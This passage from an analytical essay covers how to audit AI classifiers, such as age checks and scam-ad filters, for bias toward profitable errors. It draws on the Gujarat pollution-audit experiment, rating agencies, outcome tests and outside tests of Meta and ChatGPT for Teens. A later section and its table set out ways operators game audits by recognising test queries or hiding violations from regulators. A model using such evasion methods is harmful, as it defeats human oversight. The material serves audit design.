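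Reason Foundation's *Unfinished Business* proposes the opposite remedy, which is to abolish the SEC's system of recognised agencies so that analysts could compete on equal terms. It predicts that this would reduce bias towards issuers. Abolition would end the guaranteed business, but as long as issuers choose the agency, a new competitor can win customers by being more lenient, and the CDO evidence suggests that its rivals would become more lenient too.

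### The Gujarat experiment

In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested what happens when polluting plants can no longer choose or pay their own auditors. They worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had been required to hire an auditor each year. The auditor visited three times, measured pollutants in the wastewater and boiler smoke, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

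Auditors had to be recertified every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their licence for an inaccurate report. Despite these seemingly strict rules, many evidently skipped some of the measurements. Plants that reported a payment had spent about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) on average for an audit, while proper measurements at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000. Many of the auditors with the best reputations told the researchers that they had scaled back or closed their auditing business because they could not produce accurate reports at a profit.

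The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. The researchers randomly selected 233 for a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover real measurements and a small profit.
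- Engineering colleges returned unannounced to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, a procedure called a back-check. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days later.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, so average pay stayed the same.

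Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system. The researchers had not warned those plants' auditors, and used the results only for the study. This meant the researchers could compare the pollution auditors reported with what the plants actually released.

| Readings late in the second year | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants: auditors reported within the legal limit | 85% | 67% |
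| All pollutants: back-checks found within the limit | 56% | 62% |
| Airborne particles: auditors reported just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
| Airborne particles: back-checks found just below the limit | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors passed 29 percentage points more readings than the back-checks supported. The reform cut this excess by roughly 80%, to about five points. Some false reporting continued, with auditors in the reformed system still placing far too many particle readings just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it).

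The clustering is hard to explain by honest error, because a careless auditor would sometimes record too much pollution and sometimes too little. An auditor who makes up a number has a reason to choose one that passes without looking suspiciously clean.

The same audit firms reported different results to the regulator depending on who had chosen them, who paid them and who might check their work, so the reform's effect did not come mainly from attracting more honest auditors. Fifteen firms worked under both systems in the second year, and nine had done so in the first. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm with itself, they found that firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading within the limit under the reformed rules.

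Plants under the reformed system also cut their pollution. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average than that of the other plants, mainly because their wastewater was cleaner. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system accounted for part of this difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, it shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

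Almost all of the improvement came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could be due to chance. The regulator's records suggest that only the worst polluters had reason to fear an accurate report, because only they were likely to face a serious penalty. When inspectors found pollution up to one and a half times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's power in fewer than 10% of cases. When they found more than ten times the limit, it did so in over 70%.

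Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the cost of the reform at $1,300 per plant and the benefit of cleaner air and water at $7,300, but they stress that both figures rest on strong assumptions. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period the colleges might have begun to collude with the auditors they checked.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of changing who pays the auditor, because the researchers introduced random assignment, central payment and back-checks together. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they doubted that some parts would work alone. A well-paid auditor can still invent readings if nobody checks them, and an auditor whose work is checked still has a reason to be lenient if they need the plant's next contract.

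Some evidence from the experiment suggests that the checks and bonuses mattered. Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, and there was no similar rise under the old system. Auditors whose work had recently been back-checked also became more accurate at plants under the old system, perhaps because they realised that someone might check those audits too. Neither comparison was randomised, so other changes at the same time could have contributed.

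More government inspections without better audits had less effect. In a separate part of the project, Duflo and colleagues roughly doubled official inspections, from two a year to four. In the preliminary results, inspectors cited more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly.

The safest choice for a regulator designing classifier audits is to copy the whole Gujarat package. The evidence from Gujarat offers little support for a law that only moves auditors' fees into a central fund, and the record of the protected rating agencies suggests such a law might disappoint.

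### How well the comparison fits classifiers

A certifier hired by an age-check company is the closest match to a Gujarat auditor. Both judge a client's product and hope the client will hire them again. An operator that sets its own threshold has a more direct conflict of interest, because it keeps the revenue from each minor or scammer the classifier misses and doesn't depend on a client to rehire it.

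A more direct conflict of interest does not guarantee a larger bias. A small audit firm that invented a reading risked little, because the regulator hardly looked at its reports. A large platform may face lawsuits, newspaper investigations and a loss of advertisers, all of which raise F. But a platform could also openly choose a lenient threshold that no law forbids, while the Gujarat auditors had to lie. The experiment is therefore good evidence about whom to trust with a measurement, but much weaker evidence about who should decide how many adults it is acceptable to restrict to avoid missing one minor.

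False reporting may not be as common in age-check certification as it was in Gujarat, either. Many Gujarat auditors charged too little to have done the work, whereas the UK's age-check scheme tests the systems it certifies. A low price could still be a warning sign. If honest testing of an age check requires several hundred people of known age, a regulator should be suspicious of a certificate that costs less than recruiting them.

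Even if a few large firms audited AI, their work would need back-checks. Reputation might restrain them more than it did the small firms in Gujarat. Duflo and colleagues note that auditors in a concentrated market have better incentives to be accurate, because each has more to lose from a scandal. But the rating business was already concentrated in three agencies when the CDO ratings failed.

Operators that set their own thresholds can also learn from rating agencies. In a 2011 study cited by Duflo and colleagues, Griffin and Tang compared two teams at a single agency. The team that monitored CDOs after issue judged them more accurately than the more business-oriented team that first rated them, and the difference between their judgments predicted later downgrades. An AI company could similarly let staff without revenue targets set the threshold, although their managers could still overrule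 them.

A classifier's decisions are easier to check than bond ratings or emissions readings. A bond may take years to default and does so only once, and a plant's emissions may change in the ten days before a back-check. A classifier makes thousands of decisions a day, and if the operator has kept the inputs, an auditor can rerun the same cases and count the errors at every possible threshold. One audit could provide more decisions than the entire CDO sample.

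An auditor who reruns the cases can reproduce the classifier's scores but still needs to know which accounts belong to minors. An operator could also tighten its threshold just for the audit. Gujarat's plants could do something similar because they knew their audit dates in advance and could run their pollution-control equipment on those days.

Better audits change behavior only if the results also have consequences. If a certifier truthfully reports that an age check lets through 12% of minors, and no rule or customer requires a lower rate, the operator has no reason to change its threshold. Gujarat's moderate polluters had similarly little reason to cut pollution.

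### An experiment on classifier audits

Age-check certification would be a good place to repeat the Gujarat experiment, because thousands of websites need checks and a tester can establish people's real ages. A regulator could recruit 200 services due for certification and randomly divide them into four groups to separate the effect of payment from the effect of checking.

| | Company chooses and pays the auditor | Regulator assigns the auditor and a central fund pays |
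|---|---|---|
| Auditor expects no back-checks | 50 services | 50 services |
| Back-checks affect the auditor's future work | 50 services | 50 services |

The auditors would receive the same fee in every group. Each would report the share of 17-year-olds the service passes and the share of young adults it stops, at the threshold real users face. A separate laboratory would then measure both rates at all 200 services without warning. In the groups without back-checks, it would use the results only for the study, as the Gujarat researchers did.

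The main outcome would be the difference between reported and measured error rates. If payment biases auditors, company-paid auditors should understate missed minors by more than assigned auditors do. If they are only careless, they should sometimes overstate errors and sometimes understate them. Understating both missed minors and wrongly stopped adults would suggest that the auditors want to make the product look good overall, which is a different problem from favouring the profitable error.

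Two hundred services would probably be enough. Suppose the difference between the reported and measured miss rates has a standard deviation of four percentage points across services. Comparing the 100 company-paid audits with the 100 assigned ones would then give a standard error of about 0.6 points (4 × √(2/100)), so the regulator could reliably detect an average understatement of two points. It would be harder to tell whether back-checks matter more when the company pays, because that comparison has a standard error of about 1.1 points.

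The laboratory should return six months later, again without warning, to see whether the services with stricter audits now miss fewer minors and how many more adults they stop. If the auditors became more honest but the services kept their old thresholds, the regulator would know it needed stronger penalties rather than more auditors.

There are too few leading AI companies to divide into groups like this. A regulator could instead have two auditors, one chosen by the company and one assigned, independently test each new classifier on the same hidden cases. This would resemble the comparison of S&P with Moody's, except that the assigned auditor would have no obligation to the company. It might take dozens of releases to distinguish bias from ordinary disagreement, but each would add a pair of reports on the same product.

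## How an audit can show which way the errors lean

Suppose two age checks each judge 1,000 users, of whom 100 are minors. The first misses 40 minors and restricts 10 adults, while the second misses 10 minors and restricts 40 adults. Each makes 50 mistakes, so both are 95% accurate. If a missed minor counts as 40 units of harm and a wrongly restricted adult as 10, as in the earlier example, the first check does 1,700 units of harm and the second 800. An operator that earns money from minors would prefer the first check and could still advertise 95% accuracy.

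These counts don't prove bias by themselves. Suppose they come from one classifier at two thresholds, and moving from the first to the second would catch 30 more minors and restrict 30 more adults. An operator that refuses to move treats restricting an adult as at least as bad as missing a minor. If it had previously declared a false alarm only a quarter as bad as a miss, its errors lean towards missed minors, the kind it profits from.

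Directional bias, or lean, is the gap between the errors an operator makes and those it would make if it followed its declared cost ratio or the judgment of a disinterested party. An audit should use the same classifier for both sets of errors. Otherwise, the operator might have had no threshold that would produce the second set, and the comparison would not show whether its choice of threshold was biased.

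### A labelled sample scored for both errors

An auditor can measure a lean most directly by running cases with known answers through the operator's system at its live settings and counting both kinds of error. For an age check, the cases could be volunteers who have shown the auditor a document proving their age. The auditor needs permission to submit them, or enough accounts to do so unannounced. If the operator also hands over the classifier's scores for these cases, the auditor can calculate both error rates at every other threshold and see which trade-offs the operator turned down.

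If the check misses 24 of 200 known minors, the measured miss rate is 12%. The 95% confidence interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 200), or roughly 7.5% to 16.5%. If all 200 were aged 16, the result would not settle whether the check meets New York's 8% limit for that age. Measuring the rate to within two percentage points takes about 1,000 minors. If one in ten users is a minor, an auditor who samples ordinary users would need about 10,000 people.

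A clean result also has limits, because ruling out lower miss rates takes more tests. A system that misses 1% of minors has about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests without a miss (0.99³⁰⁰), so passing all 300 suggests that the true rate is no higher than about 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean tests. Kaur calculates that if the suspected rate is below about 14 in a million, even 100,000 clean tests cannot halve the odds that the true rate is the suspected rate rather than half of it. This design therefore suits audits of age checks much better than audits of classifiers that detect requests for help with biological weapons.

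Those calculations assume that the tests are independent and that the sample resembles real use. *You Get What You Sample* (2026), a study of website security, shows that random samples from one list of websites understated how common security problems were by about 30% compared with a broader collection of web pages, and that larger samples did not help. An age-check auditor who recruits cooperative children through schools could make the same mistake, because few of them may try the tricks that other children use.

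The errors an auditor can find also depend on whether the sample is taken before or after moderation, a distinction made in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), which discusses audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. A sample of advertisements still running can contain missed scams but no wrongly removed advertisements. To measure which way the errors lean, the auditor needs a sample from before moderation, or a second sample from the removed advertisements.

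Appeal records can give a minimum number of false alarms. If an operator says that only 300 of its 10,000 removals were wrong but has reversed 600 of them on appeal, its claim is false, provided the reversals were genuine corrections. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) explains that low participation in appeals makes such contradictions rarer but no less valid. Confirmed reports from parents similarly give a minimum number of missed minors. However, comparing the two minimums would not show which way the errors lean, because misjudged adults appeal far more often than parents report.

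### Cases just below the threshold

An auditor can also apply the kind of below-threshold testing U.S. Bank did to any classifier that produces scores. The auditor needs those scores, or at least the system's ranking of the cases, and some way to establish the right answers.

The result shows how the operator weighs the two kinds of error, even if its scores are poorly calibrated. Suppose 76 of 200 accounts just below the threshold belong to minors. By leaving all 200 alone, the operator misses 76 minors to spare 124 adults. It therefore treats wrongly restricting an adult as at least 76 / 124, or 0.61, times as bad as missing a minor. Allowing for sampling error, this ratio is between about 0.45 and 0.81. An operator that had declared a ratio of 0.25 should have left accounts alone only if they were less than 20% likely to belong to minors, so this result would show that its errors lean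 toward missing minors.

The auditor has to keep the band of scores narrow. Items further below the threshold are less likely to be true cases, so including them makes the operator look better than it should.

This test cannot find cases that the system drops for some other reason. Besides capping its alerts, U.S. Bank stopped its rules from raising a new alert on any account that had triggered one in the previous 90 days. According to FinCEN, a 2013 review of three rules found that this block had suppressed about 6,888 alerts worth investigating. An auditor looking only at alerts just under the caps could have missed them.

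### Results heaped just inside a limit

An auditor who can see only reported results can check whether too many of them barely pass. Suppose age checks are allowed to miss at most 15% of 17-year-olds. If many companies report their rates, roughly as many should fall between 14% and 15% as between 15% and 16%, because nothing about the technology changes at 15%. If 30 companies report a rate just inside the limit and four report one just outside, chance is a very unlikely explanation, because 30 is more than four standard deviations above the 17 expected from an even split.

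Some companies may have reached a rate just under the limit honestly, by adjusting their thresholds until they met it or by failing a first test and improving before trying again. If so, the heap shows that companies use all the leniency the law allows, which is a different problem from false reporting. The auditor can tell the two apart by repeating some of the measurements, as researchers did with the pollution readings in Gujarat. Heaping is also weak evidence against any single company, since some would have a rate just under the limit, such as 14.8%, anyway.

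### A disinterested judge on the same cases

If two judges are equally skilled, follow the same rules and use the same threshold, each should be the stricter one in about half of their disagreements. Suppose an operator and an independent reviewer judge the same 1,000 advertisements and disagree on 75. If the operator allowed 60 that the reviewer banned, and banned 15 that the reviewer allowed, the operator is more lenient. For this comparison, the auditor needs the cases and the operator's decisions but not its scores.

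An audit's sample must include cases that either judge might have rejected. The examples that Singapore's police sent to Meta do not meet this condition, because the police had already classed every one as a scam. The two could disagree in only one direction, so the exercise could not show whether Meta also banned advertisements that the police would have allowed.

The outside judge may also be biased. Police officers are held responsible for fraud but lose nothing when an honest business loses its account, so they might ban too many accounts. A panel that includes both fraud investigators and small advertisers would be a better judge, especially if its members don't know what the operator decided.

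### Overrides and changes set against revenue

Staff often overrule a classifier, and an auditor can count the overrides in each direction. The auditor needs the override log, the revenue from each customer and a sample of the overridden cases. If reviewers release flagged advertisements because the advertisements are honest, few of them should turn out to be scams. Rating agencies' upward adjustments to the credit ratings of pooled debt failed a similar check, since the products with the largest adjustments later did worse.

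A one-sided count of overrides is weak evidence by itself, because the process may permit only one kind of override. Horwitz (2025), a Reuters reporter, writes that Meta gives its Chinese partner agencies a human review before it removes a flagged advertisement, and that this review can take days or never happen. A reviewer who sees only flagged advertisements can release them but cannot catch the ones the classifier missed.

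It is more useful to ask who gets this review. If it is meant to prevent mistakes, an ordinary advertiser with the same score should get it too. One of the agencies, Yinolink, promised clients an "80% lower chance of suspension than other regular agents".

A log of proposed threshold changes lets the auditor see how the operator weighs safety against revenue over time. For each proposal, the operator would record the date, the reason and the expected effects on missed cases, false alarms and revenue. Suppose it approved 16 of 20 proposals that cost little revenue but only 6 of 20 that cost a lot, although staff expected all 40 to prevent about the same amount of harm and cause about the same number of false alarms. The difference in approval rates is nearly four standard errors, so revenue would be the likely explanation.

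The log has to include rejected proposals. When Meta eased its enforcement against Chinese advertisers in late 2024, it also shelved measures that had worked in internal tests, which a list of completed changes would omit. The log should also cover retraining, strike counts and review staffing.

An auditor who only compares the dates of threshold changes with revenue can be misled. Meta's staff noticed that scams fall worldwide during China's October holiday, when legitimate Chinese advertisers may also be less active. A threshold change in that week could appear to reduce scams or revenue without doing either.

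### Inferring a threshold without the scores

Researchers who study discrimination often have to infer a threshold from decisions alone. In *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) examined whether police in North Carolina searched some groups of drivers on weaker evidence than others. An auditor could use the same method to test whether a platform requires stronger evidence to ban advertisers who spend more. In that analysis, bans would replace searches and confirmed fraud would replace contraband.

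If searches of one group find contraband less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence, but success rates can also differ when officers apply the same threshold to everyone. Suppose every white driver has either a 1% or a 75% chance of carrying contraband, and every black driver either a 1% or a 50% chance. If officers search anyone above 10%, 75% of their searches of white drivers succeed and only 50% of their searches of black drivers do. The success rate averages everyone above the threshold, so it doesn't show how officers treat the people close to it, who are the ones a double standard would affect. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality.

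In their threshold test, Simoiu and colleagues assume that officers estimate each driver's chance of carrying contraband and search when it exceeds a threshold for that driver's group. The share of a group's drivers who are searched is then the share whose risk is above the threshold, and the success rate of those searches is the average risk of the drivers searched.

For one group in one police department, the data provide these two numbers, but there are three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and the spread of risk, so many combinations would fit. The researchers therefore assume that a group's average risk and spread each combine an effect of the group with an effect of the department. With four groups and 100 departments, this leaves 606 unknowns and 800 observed numbers. The model then estimates the thresholds that best fit the data from all the departments together.

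| Drivers | Share searched | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

Across 4.5 million traffic stops, searches of black and white drivers succeeded at similar rates, but the estimated threshold for searching black drivers was less than half that for white drivers. In Raleigh, the threshold test found that officers treated black drivers more harshly, with thresholds of 6% for black drivers and 9% for white drivers. The success rates alone would suggest the opposite, because searches of black drivers succeeded 16% of the time, compared with 13% for white drivers.

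To apply the test to advertising, a regulator would need only the numbers of advertisers, bans and confirmed frauds for each spending group in each country, which it could demand without seeing the classifier. But the test would compare groups only with each other. A platform that required 95% certainty before banning anyone would pass, because it treated large and small advertisers alike.

The method also depends heavily on its assumptions. *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact* (2018) warns that using it requires considerable statistical knowledge. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, add that its estimates are sensitive to the exact form of the model and are not determined by the data alone.

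Gaebler and Goel propose a simpler test that compares both how often each group is subject to a decision and how often that decision proves correct. Suppose a platform bans 3% of small advertisers and 80% of those bans prove correct, while it bans 1% of large advertisers and 95% of those prove correct. The platform bans large advertisers less often and is right more often when it does, so it is probably applying a higher threshold to them.

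This conclusion is certain only if the share of large advertisers steadily rises or steadily falls as the risk of fraud increases. The condition can fail if fraud is easier to recognise in one group, as it may well be among large advertisers, who have longer records. The researchers found that the condition held approximately in data on lending, law school admissions, bail and police stops, but nobody has shown that it holds for advertisers.

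An auditor who has the scores can avoid most of these assumptions by sampling cases just below the threshold in each group. If 10% of the small advertisers sampled are fraudsters but 60% of the large ones are, the platform demands stronger evidence before acting against the large ones.

### Covert accounts and the Reuters advertisements

An outsider without access to the operator's records can still pose as a customer. In November 2025, Horwitz ran ads on Facebook and Instagram that asked whether viewers wanted to earn 10% a week, an annual return of more than 14,000%. Meta's rules prohibit promotions for get-rich-quick schemes.

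Horwitz found three advertising agencies that offered access to protected accounts. None objected when told that the advertisements would break Meta's rules. Each account cost $30 or less to set up, and Meta's systems began approving the advertisements within 20 minutes. They ran for a week and reached more than 20,000 people in the United States, Europe, India and Brazil. Meta's own tool suggested improvements, including the line "Tired of living paycheck to paycheck?" Dozens of people responded, and Horwitz told them the offer was a test.

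The test proves that a prohibited ad could run through accounts that Meta protected. It cannot show how often this happens, because the reporter bought only a few hundred dollars' worth of ads and chose agencies that seemed willing. In an early test outside the protected accounts, Meta quickly shut down a flagged ad, and this is the most useful detail for measuring which way the errors lean.

A regulator could run a larger version of Horwitz's test by placing 100 identical advertisements through protected accounts and 100 through ordinary ones. If 80 of the protected advertisements and 30 of the ordinary ones stayed up, the content could not explain the difference. The regulator could also measure false alarms by adding honest advertisements that resemble scams. It would need legal permission and a way to keep the public from losing money. Horwitz handled this by having lawyers check the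 wording and by never taking payment.

### The tests of ChatGPT for Teens

On October 7, 2026, the American advocacy group Common Sense Media published *ChatGPT for Teens*, a larger outside test by its research arm, the Youth AI Safety Institute. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before OpenAI launched its teen version in August and half afterwards. The institute concluded that ChatGPT posed an "unacceptable risk" to under-18s, but found that some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role play.

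To test OpenAI's age prediction, adults posed as young teenagers on several accounts registered to 19-year-olds. Over seven days they sent about 1,000 prompts about subjects such as puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. In some, they told ChatGPT they were 13, and it acknowledged this in its replies. OpenAI never moved any of the accounts to the teen version.

The 1,000 prompts are a smaller sample than they seem, because OpenAI classifies accounts rather than prompts. If there were five accounts, the predictor could catch 45% of such users and still have a 5% chance of missing all five. The accounts were also new and belonged to adults posing as teenagers, so they may have lacked signals that real teenagers give.

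OpenAI also objected to the timing. In *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026), the company says it deliberately relies on several signals instead of a user's word, and can take up to two weeks to predict an age. In the meantime, it gives users some extra protections, though weaker ones than in the teen version. The institute's test ended halfway through that period. Replying for the institute in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, Fowler (2026) says seven days is a long time for a child to go without protections meant for them. That is a fair criticism of the delay, even if the predictor works eventually. A teenager who opened a new account every two weeks might never reach the teen version.

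In the institute's test of crisis support, three child and adolescent psychiatrists with no stake in the result decided in advance which of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource, and chose 201. Before the launch, ChatGPT offered a hotline, a named type of professional or a general medical resource in 77% of those cases. After the launch it did so in 74%, so it missed more than a quarter.

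With about 200 prompts, a fall of three points could easily be chance. The share of responses that named a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, which is harder to attribute to chance. The launch may not have caused the fall, because OpenAI could have changed the underlying model between the two rounds. The share of ChatGPT's responses that encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult also rose, from 87% to 94%.

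OpenAI said its own larger dataset showed an increase in hotline resources displayed to under-18s during the period. The increase could mean that ChatGPT missed fewer crises, that more teenagers raised the subject, or that ChatGPT gave more unnecessary referrals. Without a miss rate, the two sets of figures do not directly conflict.

OpenAI's strongest objection concerns alerts to parents. Testers discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for up to an hour on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, and no parent account received an alert. OpenAI said that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts work. The institute found that some of its accounts had been linked for longer, but it does not say how many. Repeating the test on accounts linked for a day would show whether the three-hour delay explains the missing alerts.

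ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI. The institute says its editorial decisions are independent, and OpenAI is unlikely to have wanted such a harsh verdict.

### Why counting misses is not enough

Neither of the institute's main findings can show that OpenAI favours the profitable error, because a test that uses only teenagers cannot distinguish a high threshold from a poor classifier. The earlier 12% figure for ChatGPT's age prediction has the same limitation.

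The small count of false alarms in the crisis test points towards poor judgement by ChatGPT rather than a high threshold. The psychiatrists thought that none of 30 prompts about ADHD needed a crisis resource, but ChatGPT offered one for 27 of them. If the institute counted resources in the same way throughout, ChatGPT referred users more often for these prompts (90%) than for those that needed a referral (74%). A higher threshold would have reduced both figures. The institute does not give a false-alarm rate for all 189 prompts that needed no resource. A missed referral also does not obviously earn OpenAI money.

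To complete the age-prediction test, testers would add real adults who might resemble teenagers, such as a middle-school teacher who asks about homework late at night. With 200 such adults and 200 real teenagers, each using ChatGPT for at least two weeks, they could estimate how often the classifier mistakes each group for the other. They would still need OpenAI's scores or its declared cost ratio to say whether the company should have chosen a different threshold.

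### How operators can game an audit

An audit becomes less useful when the operator can predict which cases the auditor will examine. In Japan, Meta removed the scam advertisements that regulators' searches were likely to find. Reuters reports that Meta then extended the method to other countries and built "a vast keyword list by country" to imitate regulators' searches. It also changed its advertising library to show only active advertisements by default, and had its systems recheck every advertisement that a new search returned. Staff wrote that they wanted problem advertisements to be "not findable" for "regulators, investigators, and journalists".

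The deletions did remove scams from the platform, as Meta says, but they can reduce the number that searches find by a much larger percentage than the total. If a platform carries 10,000 scam advertisements and regulators' searches reach 500, deleting those 500 leaves none for the searches to find but reduces the total by only 5%.

A company can do the same with test cases sent to a classifier. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) points out that manipulation is easier when a platform knows all the auditor's queries before answering. The company may need to change very few answers. If the classifier misses 24 of 200 minors, changing 14 results would reduce the apparent miss rate from 12% to 5%. If it misses 3 of 25, changing two would reduce the rate from 12% to 4%. *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) proves a similar result for audits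 that compare how a model treats two groups, and proposes a way to query the model that stops the company from tailoring its answers to the test.

A second measurement by somebody else is useful because the auditor can be part of the deception too. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers a platform that acts through a colluding auditor.

| Design | How an operator could game it | What makes that harder |
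|---|---|---|
| Labelled sample | Recognise the test cases and use a stricter threshold for them | Sample decisions the system has already made |
| Below-threshold testing | Leave likely minors unscored | Sample unscored accounts as well |
| Results heaped inside a limit | Invent results spread further from the limit | Measure some of them again |
| Disinterested judge | Send the judge only easy cases | Let the auditor draw the cases |
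| Overrides | Exempt valuable customers before the classifier runs | Count every exemption as an override |
| Log of changes | Change staffing or strike counts instead of the threshold | Log everything that affects errors |
| Covert accounts | Recognise testers by their devices or payment details | Recruit ordinary users |
| Threshold test | Use a narrow definition of fraud | Have outsiders confirm the outcomes |

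The best protection is for the auditor to draw a secret random sample of decisions from live traffic. If the auditor chooses the cases after the system has judged them, the operator can improve the result only by treating all its users better. To stop the operator from rewriting its records, the auditor can require a digital fingerprint of each day's decisions, which would no longer match if anyone changed those records later.

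Such sampling is practical at scale. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes a system that makes daily estimates of how much prohibited content a platform carries, using probability samples labeled by a language model. An auditor can label fewer cases by sampling suspicious ones more often and giving each less weight, so that a case ten times as likely to be sampled counts a tenth as much.

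Random sampling doesn't give the auditor correct labels, however. If the auditor asks 1,000 users to prove their age, minors may be the most likely to refuse. Suppose 700 provide proof and 5% of them are minors, while 20% of the 300 who refuse are minors. The true share is 9.5%, nearly twice the 5% found among those who provided proof. Labels can also be wrong in ways a larger sample wouldn't fix. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* warns that if the classifier, the reviewers and the auditor all misread a policy in the same way, the check fails without showing any error.

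### A minimum audit

A workable audit of a large platform's age check could combine five of these designs:

1. Before the audit, the platform declares its cost ratio in writing, for example that a wrongly restricted adult is a quarter as bad as a missed minor. It also starts sending the auditor daily fingerprints of its decisions.
2. The auditor secretly draws 300 accounts from just below the threshold, half of them from the accounts that bring in the most revenue. It draws larger random samples of restricted accounts, unrestricted accounts and accounts that the classifier never scored.
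3. Reviewers who do not work for the platform, and do not know its decisions, establish the users' ages. They report how many users refused to take part and how much the results would change if most of those were minors.
4. The platform hands over its overrides, exemptions and proposed changes, including rejected ones, with the expected effect of each on revenue.
5. Volunteers of known age open accounts without telling the platform. The auditor checks that the decisions they experience match the platform's records.

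At a declared ratio of 0.25, no more than about 20% of the accounts just below the threshold should belong to minors. If the true share were 20%, a random sample of 300 of these accounts would rarely contain more than 25% minors. If the true share is 38%, the platform's errors lean towards missing minors, whatever its reasons.

Comparing accounts by revenue helps explain why the errors lean one way. If 18% of the low-revenue accounts in that sample belong to minors but 40% of the high-revenue ones do, the platform is requiring stronger evidence before it restricts users who bring in more money. Auditors could then use the log to find out whether staff chose this or the classifier learned it from one-sided complaints.

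Both groups could also come out at 20% while thousands of minors remain among the accounts the classifier never scored. The random sample of those accounts would show roughly how many minors the platform missed this way.
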